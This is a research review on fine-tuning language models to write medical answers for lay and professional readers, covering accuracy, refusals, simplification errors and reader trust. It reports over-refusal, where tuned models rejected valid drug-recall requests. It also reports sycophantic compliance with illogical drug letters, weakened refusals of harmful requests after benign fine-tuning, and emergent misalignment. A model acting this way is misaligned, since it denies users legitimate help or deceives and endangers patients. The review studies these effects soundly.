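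Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause of the lost accuracy, which goes further than their results allow. In the Oxford study, Qwen 32B's error rate on plain questions rose by about 1 percentage point after cold training and about 10 after warm training, although both sets of training answers came from the same conversations. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, and they used a multiple-choice version of MedQA, a format in which warmth did little harm in the Oxford study too. Both sets of results could hold if small models lose accuracy after almost any mismatched fine-tuning, while larger ones lose it mainly after warm training. Settling this would require training a large model on the unchanged answers, which neither team did.

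Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to the question of register. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, 1,000 of them medical questions, from the same kinds of task as the tests. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers that was warm throughout, and another in which the tone depended on the subject, with a professional tone for medicine. The professional tone gave no clear advantage:

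| Model | MedQA, warm | MedQA, professional | Medical-o1, warm | Medical-o1, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59 | 55 | 47 | 46 |
| Qwen3 | 68 | 64 | 43 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 64 | 46 | 48 |

Most of these scores are within a few points of the base models'. Training on relevant medical questions seems to have prevented most of the damage, whatever the tone of the answers. That is encouraging for developers of a two-register model, who would train on medical questions anyway. But GPT-4o wrote the two sets of answers separately, so they may differ in content as well as tone.

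### From warm wording to lay wording

The Oxford study's rewriting prompt for the warm style called for relaxed, informal language with contractions, which many lay answers share. It also called for reassurance, personal closeness and validation of the user's feelings. One warm model began a medical answer with "I totally get where you're coming from!" before suggesting bipolar disorder. The study did not test the features of this style separately, so it doesn't show that lay wording alone causes errors.

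Lay answers aren't always warm. "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin. It can make you bleed badly" uses everyday words but offers no sympathy and is as direct as the cold style. ProSwitch's casual style, with its analogies and phrasal verbs, is closer to the warm one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off between warmth and accuracy from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. If so, the validation is a more likely cause of the errors than the informal vocabulary, and a plain lay style should be safer than a chatty, comforting one.

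The study shows that a model can become less accurate after training on rewritten answers, even when the rewriter was told to keep the content. This happened with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

A direct test would train one adapter on professional versions of a set of clinician-checked medical answers and another on lay versions with the same content. A third adapter, trained on the answers before any rewriting, would show the effect of fine-tuning alone. Each model would then answer the same new questions. No computer-science preprint seems to report such an experiment, though a medical journal may have published one. Liao and colleagues inferred a shift in meaning from a LoRA-tuned model's internal activity, but this is only indirect evidence.

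Training for easier reading has reduced accuracy in at least one study. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for writing near a sixth-grade level with few professional terms. They measured accuracy by having another model use each answer to respond to a multiple-choice question. Readability improved a lot, but accuracy often fell because the answers were too simple to contain the necessary information. The 36,060 training questions had no reference answers, so the training could not check an answer against a correct one.

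Rewriting a given text seems safer than answering from memory. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026), models fine-tuned to put medical texts into plain language scored higher on automatic measures of factuality, and a model acting as judge rated their output more complete. Automatic scores like these have weaknesses, but they suggest that learning plain language doesn't always reduce accuracy.

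A professional style has risks of its own. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that telling small models to answer as a practising physician lowered their accuracy. In the worst case, Phi-3 Mini's score on MedQA fell from 48.0% to 26.5%. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares three medically trained models with their general counterparts. Model judges gave all six similar average risk scores, between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the kinds of risk differed. The study attributes part of the difference to training on biomedical texts, which seems to have made some models give less advice on dosing and sound more confident. Training a professional register on research papers could have the same side effect.

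### Weaker refusals after harmless training data

Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that this could happen even when the training data were harmless. According to *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, led to more harmful output in eleven categories. Other researchers have since linked the effect to changes in the parts of a model that support refusals, and developed filters to remove the riskiest training examples.

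Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four small models with LoRA to test the effect of empathetic training data. One set of conversations came from EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection about people's feelings, and another had blunt, sceptical users. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
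| None | 40 | 60 | 37 | 94 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75 | 88 | 59 | 90 |
| Conversations with blunt users | 36 | 43 | 34 | 51 |

Three of the four models became much less safe after training on the conversations about feelings, even though these contained no harmful requests. All four became safer when the training data included blunt users. Cheung and Yang also repeated the Oxford method of warm rewriting, after which harmful requests succeeded more often in two of the four models.

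That conflicts with the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford that training did not weaken refusals. The models and tests were different, but the training data may matter too. Ibrahim and colleagues made refusals one of six equally common types of conversation to preserve their models' ability to refuse. A collection of friendly chats about feelings contains few requests that call for refusal.

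If a typical set of lay medical answers contains only reasonable questions and helpful answers, the model gets thousands of examples of answering and none of declining. It might then be more willing to tell someone how much of a drug would be fatal, or to approve a double dose. Checking the answers for medical errors would not reveal this problem, because each answer may be correct. Developers should include some lay answers that decline or send the patient to a doctor, and retest whether the model refuses unsafe requests after training.

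### Wrong answers in the training data

If unchecked training answers are wrong, they can also harm a model's behaviour on other subjects. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on bad advice or insecure code recommended illegal acts or expressed disturbing views. In some of the 2025 experiments, the bad advice was medical, and the models misbehaved on subjects unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

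Those experiments used answers that were wrong on purpose, while the errors in a set of lay answers would be accidental and mixed with correct ones. Still, if GPT-4's training answers for ProSwitch were about as accurate as GPT-4-Turbo's answers in that study, more than a quarter would have failed the medical researchers' check. Zong and colleagues report no test for bad behaviour on other subjects.

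Accidental errors in the training data are more likely to make the model repeat the wrong claims it learned, such as those about nicotine or warfarin, than to make it misbehave broadly. Broad misbehaviour would be harder to notice, though, because developers of a medical chatbot have little reason to ask it about money or the law. They could check for it with little effort by asking a few dozen questions on such subjects before and after training.

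### Training a model to reject false premises

Fine-tuning can also reduce sycophancy. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models would go along with requests that made no medical sense. The researchers asked each model to write a letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, and the models could match the names correctly when asked. Even so, all three GPT models wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, Llama 3 8B for 47, and Llama 3 70B for 29.

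Prompting helped the stronger models. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 of the good answers that larger models had given to this prompt. Training the Llama model took less than an hour and would cost under $10 on rented hardware.

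The tests used cancer drugs that were not in the training examples:

| Model | Rejected before training | Rejected after training | Rejected with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The models also learned to reject similar mistakes about singers, writers and places, and their scores on ten tests of general and medical knowledge hardly changed. So 300 examples were enough to teach a small model to use knowledge it already had, whereas training on 3,667 warm answers had made larger models use theirs less. In both cases another model wrote the training answers, but the answers demonstrated different behaviour.

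Tuning also made the models refuse some valid requests. In the paper, the tuned GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests and the tuned Llama 3 8B with only 12, although according to Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the tuned models did not begin to reject reasonable requests. Half of the 20 concerned real drug recalls, where a refusal could keep a patient from a necessary warning. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising, since all 300 training examples were requests that the model should reject.

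Chen and colleagues did not train a style, so it is unknown whether their method would work if the model were also trained to use lay language. This would be easy to test. Some of the lay training answers could correct a patient who is wrong. For example, if a patient thinks ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the answer could be "No, that mix can make you bleed badly." Other answers should agree with a patient who is right, so that the model does not learn to contradict everyone.

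## Expert review of what simplified medical text leaves out or gets wrong

An accuracy score counts wrong answers but rarely shows what went wrong. Experts who compare simplified medical texts with the originals find several kinds of error, some of which involve no false statement. The table gives a short example of each kind. All are invented except the last, which comes from *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (2022), an early study in which reviewers checked simplified radiology reports.

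| Error | Original | Misleading lay version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | Potassium-rich foods can help lower blood pressure, but may be dangerous in chronic kidney disease | Potassium-rich foods can help lower your blood pressure |
| Lost urgency | A baby under 3 months with a fever over 38°C needs emergency care | See a doctor if your baby has a fever |
| Hedge turned into a fact | The lump is probably benign | The lump is harmless |
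| Claim widened to more people | The drug reduced migraines in adults who had them every week | The drug prevents migraines |
| Misleading analogy | Use this steroid inhaler every day to prevent attacks | This inhaler is a fire extinguisher for your lungs |
| Invented detail | No statement about brain damage | The "brain does not seem to be damaged" |

The lay versions about potassium and fever are true but incomplete. Because of what they leave out, someone with kidney disease could eat more potassium, or a parent could wait two days for an appointment. The inhaler analogy is wrong only in implying that the patient should wait for an attack before using the inhaler.

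Analogies are a particular risk in a casual style. Zong and colleagues asked the untuned Llama2-Chat about neddylation, a process in which a cell attaches a small protein to other proteins. Its lay answer compared the process to "molecular glue", a tag and a secret handshake, while ProSwitch used only the tag. The tag is close to the truth, but the glue suggests that neddylation sticks proteins to each other.

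In the 2022 radiology study, reviewers marked incorrect passages in 51% of their reviews and listed missing information in 22%. Some of these passages were vague rather than false. For example, ChatGPT had changed "abdomen" to "stomach", which could mislead a patient whose problem is in the liver.

### Error rates in simplified reports

Serious errors are less common than those figures suggest. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a review of later studies, reports clinically relevant invented content and distorted qualifiers in about 2% to 7% of outputs. In one large study it describes, clinicians rated 80.6% of 1,982 summaries "very good". At 7%, though, a hospital that sent out 1,000 simplified reports a week would send 70 with a clinically relevant error. The rate also depends on who checks the outputs, since raters agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.3.

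Small models that a hospital could run on its own computers make the same kinds of error. UC3M's *Nuevas herramientas de IA para simplificar informes médicos y mejorar la comunicación* announces a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* by Paloma Martínez and colleagues at the Carlos III University of Madrid. They used 50 medical reports from clinical cases supplied by an Andalusian society of family doctors. Experts in simplifying information wrote three independent plain versions of each report. The researchers used both sets of texts to fine-tune and test six models from four families, each with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

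All four model families produced oversimplified text that left out clinical details the patient needed. Their text also contained invented or altered facts and fragmented or disjointed passages. The announcement is good evidence that these errors are widespread among small models, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often a patient would encounter one. It also doesn't identify who found the errors.

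Training on versions written by experts did not prevent the omissions, possibly because the experts specialised in accessibility rather than medicine and so left things out too. Comparing the three versions of each report is one way to check this. A detail that all three writers kept is probably essential, and a clinician could review the details that all three dropped.

### Claims that grow wider in a summary

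A summary can report a finding correctly but misstate whom it applies to. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles.

A text counted as generalised if it described a result as true of a whole group without giving a number, put the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Suppose a paper reports that 40 of 60 patients slept better on a drug. "The drug helps people sleep" is generalised because it drops the numbers and uses the present tense. "Doctors should prescribe the drug" is generalised because it makes a recommendation that the researchers may have deliberately left out.

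The table gives the percentage of texts that were generalised, for the 100 medical abstracts and their summaries.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of these four models. The request may have led the models to state the findings more firmly, though the study did not test the cause. Developers might get better results by asking for specific content, such as who took part in a trial and how many of them benefited.

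Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. In the paper's abstract, the models' summaries are described as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations than the experts', but this overstates the result, because the underlying figure, 4.85, is a ratio of odds. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised, their odds would be 0.25 (0.2/0.8). Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which means 55% of the models' summaries would be generalised. That is 2.7 times the experts' rate, which is still a large difference.

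Some of the generalisations may be justified. If many trials agree that a drug works, "the drug works" is a fair statement and much easier to read than a list of trial results. The researchers measured whether a summary made broader claims than its source, not whether the wider evidence supported those claims. Their prompts asked for summaries rather than lay language, so the broader claims can come from shortening a text, and a summary written for clinicians could have the same fault.

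### Rules that protect content make text harder to read

In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) tested instructions telling a model to preserve any uncertainty and stick to the facts when it writes summaries from data instead of from an existing text. Each of their 500 records covered one day of menstrual-health tracking, with entries such as cycle day, hours of sleep and heart rate. A program generated the records from known relationships between the cycle, sleep and heart rate, and no clinician reviewed them.

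GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and the small Phi-4-mini each summarised every record under three prompts, which produced 4,500 summaries. The basic prompt asked for a summary with few restrictions. Another prompt added rules about staying with the evidence, expressing uncertainty and avoiding diagnoses. The last one combined these rules with lay definitions of medical terms. The researchers scored the summaries automatically, mainly on four measures:

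- **Faithfulness** is the share of a summary's claims that the record does not support, according to a classifier. If 3 of 12 claims lack support, the score is 0.25.
- **Uncertainty** applies to records with missing data or a low confidence score. It is the share of claims about matters such as ovulation or trends that contain no hedge.
- **Omission** is the share of the record's main facts that the classifier cannot find in the summary.
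- **Urgency** is a rating of tone by another model, from 0 for reassuring to 1 for alarming. It has no correct value, because the rating ignores whether the record gives any cause for alarm.

The table averages the results over the three models.

| Measure | Basic prompt | Rules | Rules and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 24.2% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Uncertain claims without a hedge | 29.7% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
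| Omitted facts | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Urgency of tone | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Reading grade | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| Medical terms per summary | 20 | 29 | 35 |

The rules reduced errors but raised the reading grade by about two. GPT-4o's summaries rose from grade 7.4, within the recommended range of 6 to 8, to 9.9 with the rules and 10.3 with both the rules and definitions. The definitions may add less difficulty than the grade suggests, because the formula doesn't account for explanations.

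The share of claims that lacked a needed hedge fell by only a sixth, while the average number of claims needing a hedge more than doubled, from 1.17 to 2.70 per summary. A patient may therefore have read more unhedged claims in total. Omissions fell from 21.9% to 13.0% for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Phi-4-mini. Ayadi and colleagues attribute that rise partly to the classifier, which can miss a fact when the model paraphrases it.

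In one of their examples, the rules did not stop GPT-4o from adding a reassuring interpretation that was not in the record. The record included the user's note "Feeling a bit off today", but GPT-4o wrote that the user's stable heart readings "suggest your body is maintaining balance". No expert checked the automatic scores against summaries like this one, so the scores measure how closely a summary matches its record, not whether it is safe.

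### Errors the model would make in any register

Some errors in lay answers do not come from simplification. When a model rewrites an existing text, reviewers can find the errors it introduced by comparing the rewrite with the original. If the model answers from scratch, it can help to compare its lay and professional answers to the same question, since the lay wording did not cause an error that appears in both.

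*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians found many errors in chatbots' answers even though the chatbots had not been asked to simplify. In late 2024, the researchers put 222 questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to four public chatbots and added no instructions. Fifteen physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated an answer "problematic" if it was worse than what a board-certified physician would write.

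Claude had the fewest problematic answers, at 21.6%, followed by Gemini at 27.5%, GPT-4o at 31.5% and Llama at 43.2%. The physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and about 13% of both GPT-4o's and Llama's. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so one doctor's strictness could affect the rates. It would affect the comparison between chatbots less, because the same doctor rated all four answers. Draelos and colleagues estimate that patients could receive over 2 million unsafe answers a month, but this is 5% of 43 million, which is the number of people in the US who ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly, not the number of questions.

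The chatbots' most common problem was failing to ask about the patient's history. For example, all four did badly on what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right answer depends heavily on how far along the pregnancy is. Poor writing, including language too technical for patients, was the rarest problem, so better wording for lay readers would have fixed few of these answers.

Some of the errors would be just as wrong in professional language. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, without warning that infants under six months should not have water. Llama recommended putting diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids, which can damage the eye. Other errors are harder to classify. Gemini suggested potassium-rich foods for high blood pressure and left out the danger for people with kidney disease. It might have included that warning for a clinician, but the study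 included no questions in professional language.

Error rates also depend on which questions are asked. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, in which half the answers were inaccurate and incomplete. The questions covered topics with plenty of online misinformation, including vaccines, stem cells and athletic performance. Neither study's rates should be applied to current models, or to a model that rewrites text a clinician has approved.

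### The levetiracetam answers, claim by claim

ProSwitch gave a professional and a lay answer on whether levetiracetam disturbs sleep, and the table lists the claims in each. Comparing them tests the plausible suspicion that a model adds detail it cannot support when it writes in a professional style and drops qualifications when it writes in a lay one. Zong and colleagues chose the question to illustrate reasoning steps and did not check whether the pharmacology in the answers was correct.

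| Claim | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The drug can disturb sleep | Both | Some, for some patients |
| It can cause daytime sleepiness | Both | Good |
| It can make it harder to fall asleep | Lay | Weak |
| GABA helps regulate sleep | Professional | Good |
| The drug disturbs sleep by increasing GABA activity | Professional | None found |
| This reduces slow-wave and REM sleep | Professional | Conflicting |
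| The loss of sleep quality adds to daytime sleepiness | Professional | Not established |
| It can cause vivid dreams and nightmares | Professional | Unclear |

Daytime sleepiness is the best-supported effect. The US drug regulator's label (FDA, 2024) lists it among the most common side effects of the extended-release tablets. *Epilepsy, Antiseizure Therapy, and Sleep Cycle Parameters* describes one set of trials in which 9.4% of patients on 1,000 milligrams a day reported it, about 5 percentage points more than on placebo.

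The evidence on insomnia is weaker. According to a copy of the label on Medthority, a site for health professionals, 5% of children on levetiracetam in trials had insomnia, compared with 3% on placebo. That is roughly 8 children out of 165 and 4 out of 131, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Real-world disproportionality analysis of sleep disturbances associated with antiseizure medications in epilepsy*, a study of side-effect reports, found no significant link between levetiracetam and sleep disturbance.

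The most serious error in the professional answer is its account of GABA. GABA is a neurotransmitter that reduces the activity of nerve cells, and some epilepsy drugs work by strengthening its effect. Levetiracetam appears to work differently. Its 2005 label, *Keppra PI*, reports that the drug did not bind to GABA receptors at concentrations up to 10 micromoles per litre. The 2006 *Keppra PI* identifies the drug's binding site as SV2A, a protein thought to help regulate the release of neurotransmitters from nerve cells, but states only that this binding "may contribute" to the drug's effect on epilepsy.

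The professional answer presents increased GABA activity as the known cause of disturbed sleep, but nothing in the label supports that. The drug could affect GABA indirectly, since SV2A is involved in releasing neurotransmitters. It is also doubtful that increased GABA activity would disturb sleep. *The bidirectional relationship between epilepsy and sleep*, a review, reports that drugs that enhance GABA appear to increase slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, although older ones, such as barbiturates, reduce it. The review also finds that drugs acting on SV2A do not seem to change sleep stages much.

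Studies disagree about how levetiracetam affects slow-wave sleep, also called deep sleep. *Effects of antiepileptic drugs on sleep architecture parameters in adults* found six studies of the drug, with very mixed results. Slow-wave sleep fell in patients with focal epilepsy, but they were also taking carbamazepine, another epilepsy drug. *Factors Affecting Sleep and Wakefulness in People with Epilepsy* describes two studies with opposite results. Slow-wave sleep decreased over three months in 29 patients taking only levetiracetam, but increased in 14 healthy adults. The professional answer may be right about slow-wave sleep in some patients, but its explanation is still unsupported.

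Sleep recordings show sleep stages rather than the content of dreams, so they cannot confirm or refute the claim about nightmares. Leaving that claim out of the lay answer may therefore have been correct.

This case supports the suspicion about professional style, because ProSwitch's professional answer added a detailed mechanism that sounds like expert knowledge and is probably wrong. The lay answer is more accurate because it gives less detail. There is little sign that the lay answer dropped qualifications, since both answers use "can" and the professional one had few other hedges.

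A comparison with the untuned Llama2-Chat is more worrying, because the tuned model, ProSwitch, sounds more certain in both registers in this example. Llama2-Chat's professional answer said that the drug "can potentially" disturb sleep and that its calming effects occur "in some individuals", and its lay answer mentioned "some people". ProSwitch's answers, as printed, contain none of these phrases. One example cannot show that tuning caused this, but it fits the concern that training on unhedged answers leads a model to drop hedges.

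Both ProSwitch answers also lack the advice that matters most for safety. According to the FDA label, patients should not drive until they know how the drug affects them, and the drug must be withdrawn gradually because of the risk of seizures. Someone who reads that a medicine is disrupting their sleep may well stop taking it. Reviewers could catch this omission by checking each answer against a list of essential points drawn up by clinicians. Comparing the two answers with each other would not be enough, at least in the published text, where the professional answer is cut off.

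### Keeping the content in plain language

Defenders of plain language can reply that a text with a missing warning is a bad plain text. Lourdes Moreno, one of the Carlos III researchers, similarly says in Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) that plain language involves organising information and guiding readers to what they need, as well as shortening sentences.

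There is decent evidence that models can simplify reports without losing much information. *Large Language Models in Cancer Imaging* describes a study in which five breast-imaging specialists gave GPT-4o's simplified versions of 21 reports high scores for factual accuracy and completeness. MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which two neuroradiologists independently checked simplified reports for omissions, inventions and imprecise wording. The reports were easier to read than the originals and had few clinically relevant errors. In a randomised trial, *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026), patients understood GPT-4o's summaries about as well as Cochrane's own.

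These results come mostly from rewriting existing text, so they are weaker evidence about answers written from memory. There may also be a limit to how simple a faithful text can be. The review of radiologist–patient communication cites a study in which simplified reports stayed accurate only at about an 11th-grade level, above the review's preferred 7th-grade level.

The levetiracetam case shows that that limit cannot apply to every answer. A fuller lay answer could read: "Yes, levetiracetam can affect sleep. Some people feel sleepy in the day, and a few may find it harder to sleep at night. Don't drive until you know how it affects you. Don't stop taking it suddenly, as that can bring on seizures." This answer includes both missing warnings and scores about grade 4.5 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, compared with about grade 7 for ProSwitch's lay answer. It is also longer, at 43 words instead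 of 30. Developers who want lay answers to keep their conditions and warnings should avoid training or prompting the model to be brief.

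## Experiments with readers on understanding, trust and confident wording

Clinicians can check whether a lay answer contains every warning, but researchers have to test readers to find out whether they understand the answer, believe it and act on it sensibly.

### Readers' ratings and readers' understanding

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, recruited 150 US crowd workers without medical training. They took 50 scientific abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, using a different prompt each time. One prompt set no particular goal, four each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and the last combined all four. Workers read one version of a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose,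 methods and results, and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as simplicity.

Readers rated GPT-4's summaries and human-written ones about equally but understood the human-written ones better. None of GPT-4's versions got significantly higher ratings than the human summaries on any quality, and only one got a significantly lower rating, on a single quality. But readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading a human summary. They also wrote down what they remembered. Guo and colleagues write in their discussion that readers recalled more from the human summaries, but their results show no significant difference in recall.

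Individual ratings correlated weakly with understanding. Among the 459 responses that passed stricter quality checks, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a comprehension score about 4 or 5 percentage points higher, assuming scores run from 0 to 1, or roughly an eighth of one question on the three-question test. A developer who relied on ratings alone would have concluded that GPT-4 wrote as well as people did.

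Reading grades would have misled the developer further. GPT-4's summaries had significantly lower grades than the human ones on all three formulas, although people understood them less well. The prompt that stressed simplicity even produced the summaries that readers rated least simple. Guo and colleagues don't know why the human summaries worked better. They were the shortest, which may have helped because readers could look back at the text while they answered.

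In the same study, only 21% of readers who called themselves experts on a summary's topic got more than two questions right, compared with 53% of those who had never come across the topic. The study excluded people with medical training, so none of these self-described experts should have had any. A chatbot that gave its professional answer to everyone who claimed expertise would also give it to people like these.

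*Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information* reports a similar mismatch. Its lay summaries of ChatGPT's answers averaged a reading grade of 7.4, within the recommended range, and at least 460 of 514 crowd workers called each of the nine summaries clear. But only 324 correctly understood the first summary, so at least 136, about a quarter, called it clear but did not correctly understand it.

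Newer models may do better than GPT-4. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 lay readers three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. The readers then asked a chatbot about three other reviews and read summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote in response to their questions. The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83; 27 people did better and 13 did worse. Practice could explain part of the gain, because everyone read the expert summaries first. The chat itself may also have taught people as much as the summary did.

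Readers also rated GPT-5.2's summaries higher on all nine qualities, including faithfulness to the research, but the ratings barely correlated with comprehension. In separate automatic tests, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader, and the share of its added explanations that could be confirmed against medical papers fell from 64% to 51%. The check used only five short passages per claim, so many of the unconfirmed explanations may be true. Even so, explanations tailored to the reader can't be verified from the source text, and readers may well like them more.

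### Trust in inaccurate answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 health questions from an online forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them.

| Quality | Rated by | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
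| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness | Laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | Laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Clear steps to take | Laypeople | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians' accuracy ratings for the best and worst models differed by 0.54 points, while the laypeople's trust ratings differed by only 0.15. The laypeople found Gemini easiest to understand, though the physicians rated it least accurate. The laypeople did notice some differences between the models, such as ChatGPT's clearer steps.

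The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but ten people can show very little about patients in general. These ten averaged about 25 years old, and all were students or graduates. If nine of them had trusted the models equally and one had rated ChatGPT 1.5 points above Gemini, that one person would have produced the whole gap of 0.15. The two groups also had different tasks, since the physicians judged whether an answer was accurate and the laypeople judged whether it sounded reliable.

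*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three larger experiments, with about 100 people in each. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians graded the answers, which the researchers sorted into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). In the second experiment, people read a mix of answers from GPT-3 and doctors without knowing who wrote them, and imagined they were the patient.

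| Answer | Share of ratings "valid" | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. But the low-accuracy group included answers that one physician marked accurate and three marked "maybe", so some of them may have contained no clear error. The graders also seem to have known that a model wrote the answers. In a follow-up test, physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers well below doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know the source saw no significant difference.

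The doctors' answers were also a modest standard for comparison. Some were hurried posts with typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. Comparing GPT-3's better answers with its worse ones is more useful because the same model wrote both, and readers' trust in the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and current models make far fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to think that lay readers have become better at spotting those that remain.

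### Calibration and the accuracy that readers infer

Readers who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by how sure it sounds. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers someone is 80% sure of are right. Overconfident wording makes readers surer of answers than their accuracy justifies.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this with 301 people in the US. The questions covered trivia and academic subjects rather than patients' problems, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers worked out each model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants saw only the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

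To compare the two, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

Calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |cₘ − aₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, cₘ is the average confidence in that group and aₘ is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose readers are 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 18 are right. Confidence is too high by 0.30 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

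The error was much larger for readers than for the models, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence and 0.5 for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

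The experiment probably exaggerates how far people overestimate chatbots in daily life. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions correctly. Someone who reasonably expects a chatbot to be right most of the time would overestimate its accuracy on these questions. This objection applies less to the finding that readers struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones.

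In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging which answers were right. This raises a concern about professional answers like ProSwitch's, which Zong and colleagues trained to include more reasoning steps. Those steps may make an answer more convincing whether or not they are correct, as with the doubtful account of levetiracetam and GABA.

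The extra words in this experiment explained why an answer might be right or why the model was unsure of it. The experiment did not test answers made longer by medical warnings or exceptions, which tell readers when the advice does not apply to them, so it doesn't show that lay answers should be as short as possible.

### What hedges do to readers

The second experiment also varied how certain the explanations sounded. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence fell with each step down in certainty, for all three models. If simplifying an answer for lay readers removes its hedges, those readers are therefore likely to be too confident in it.

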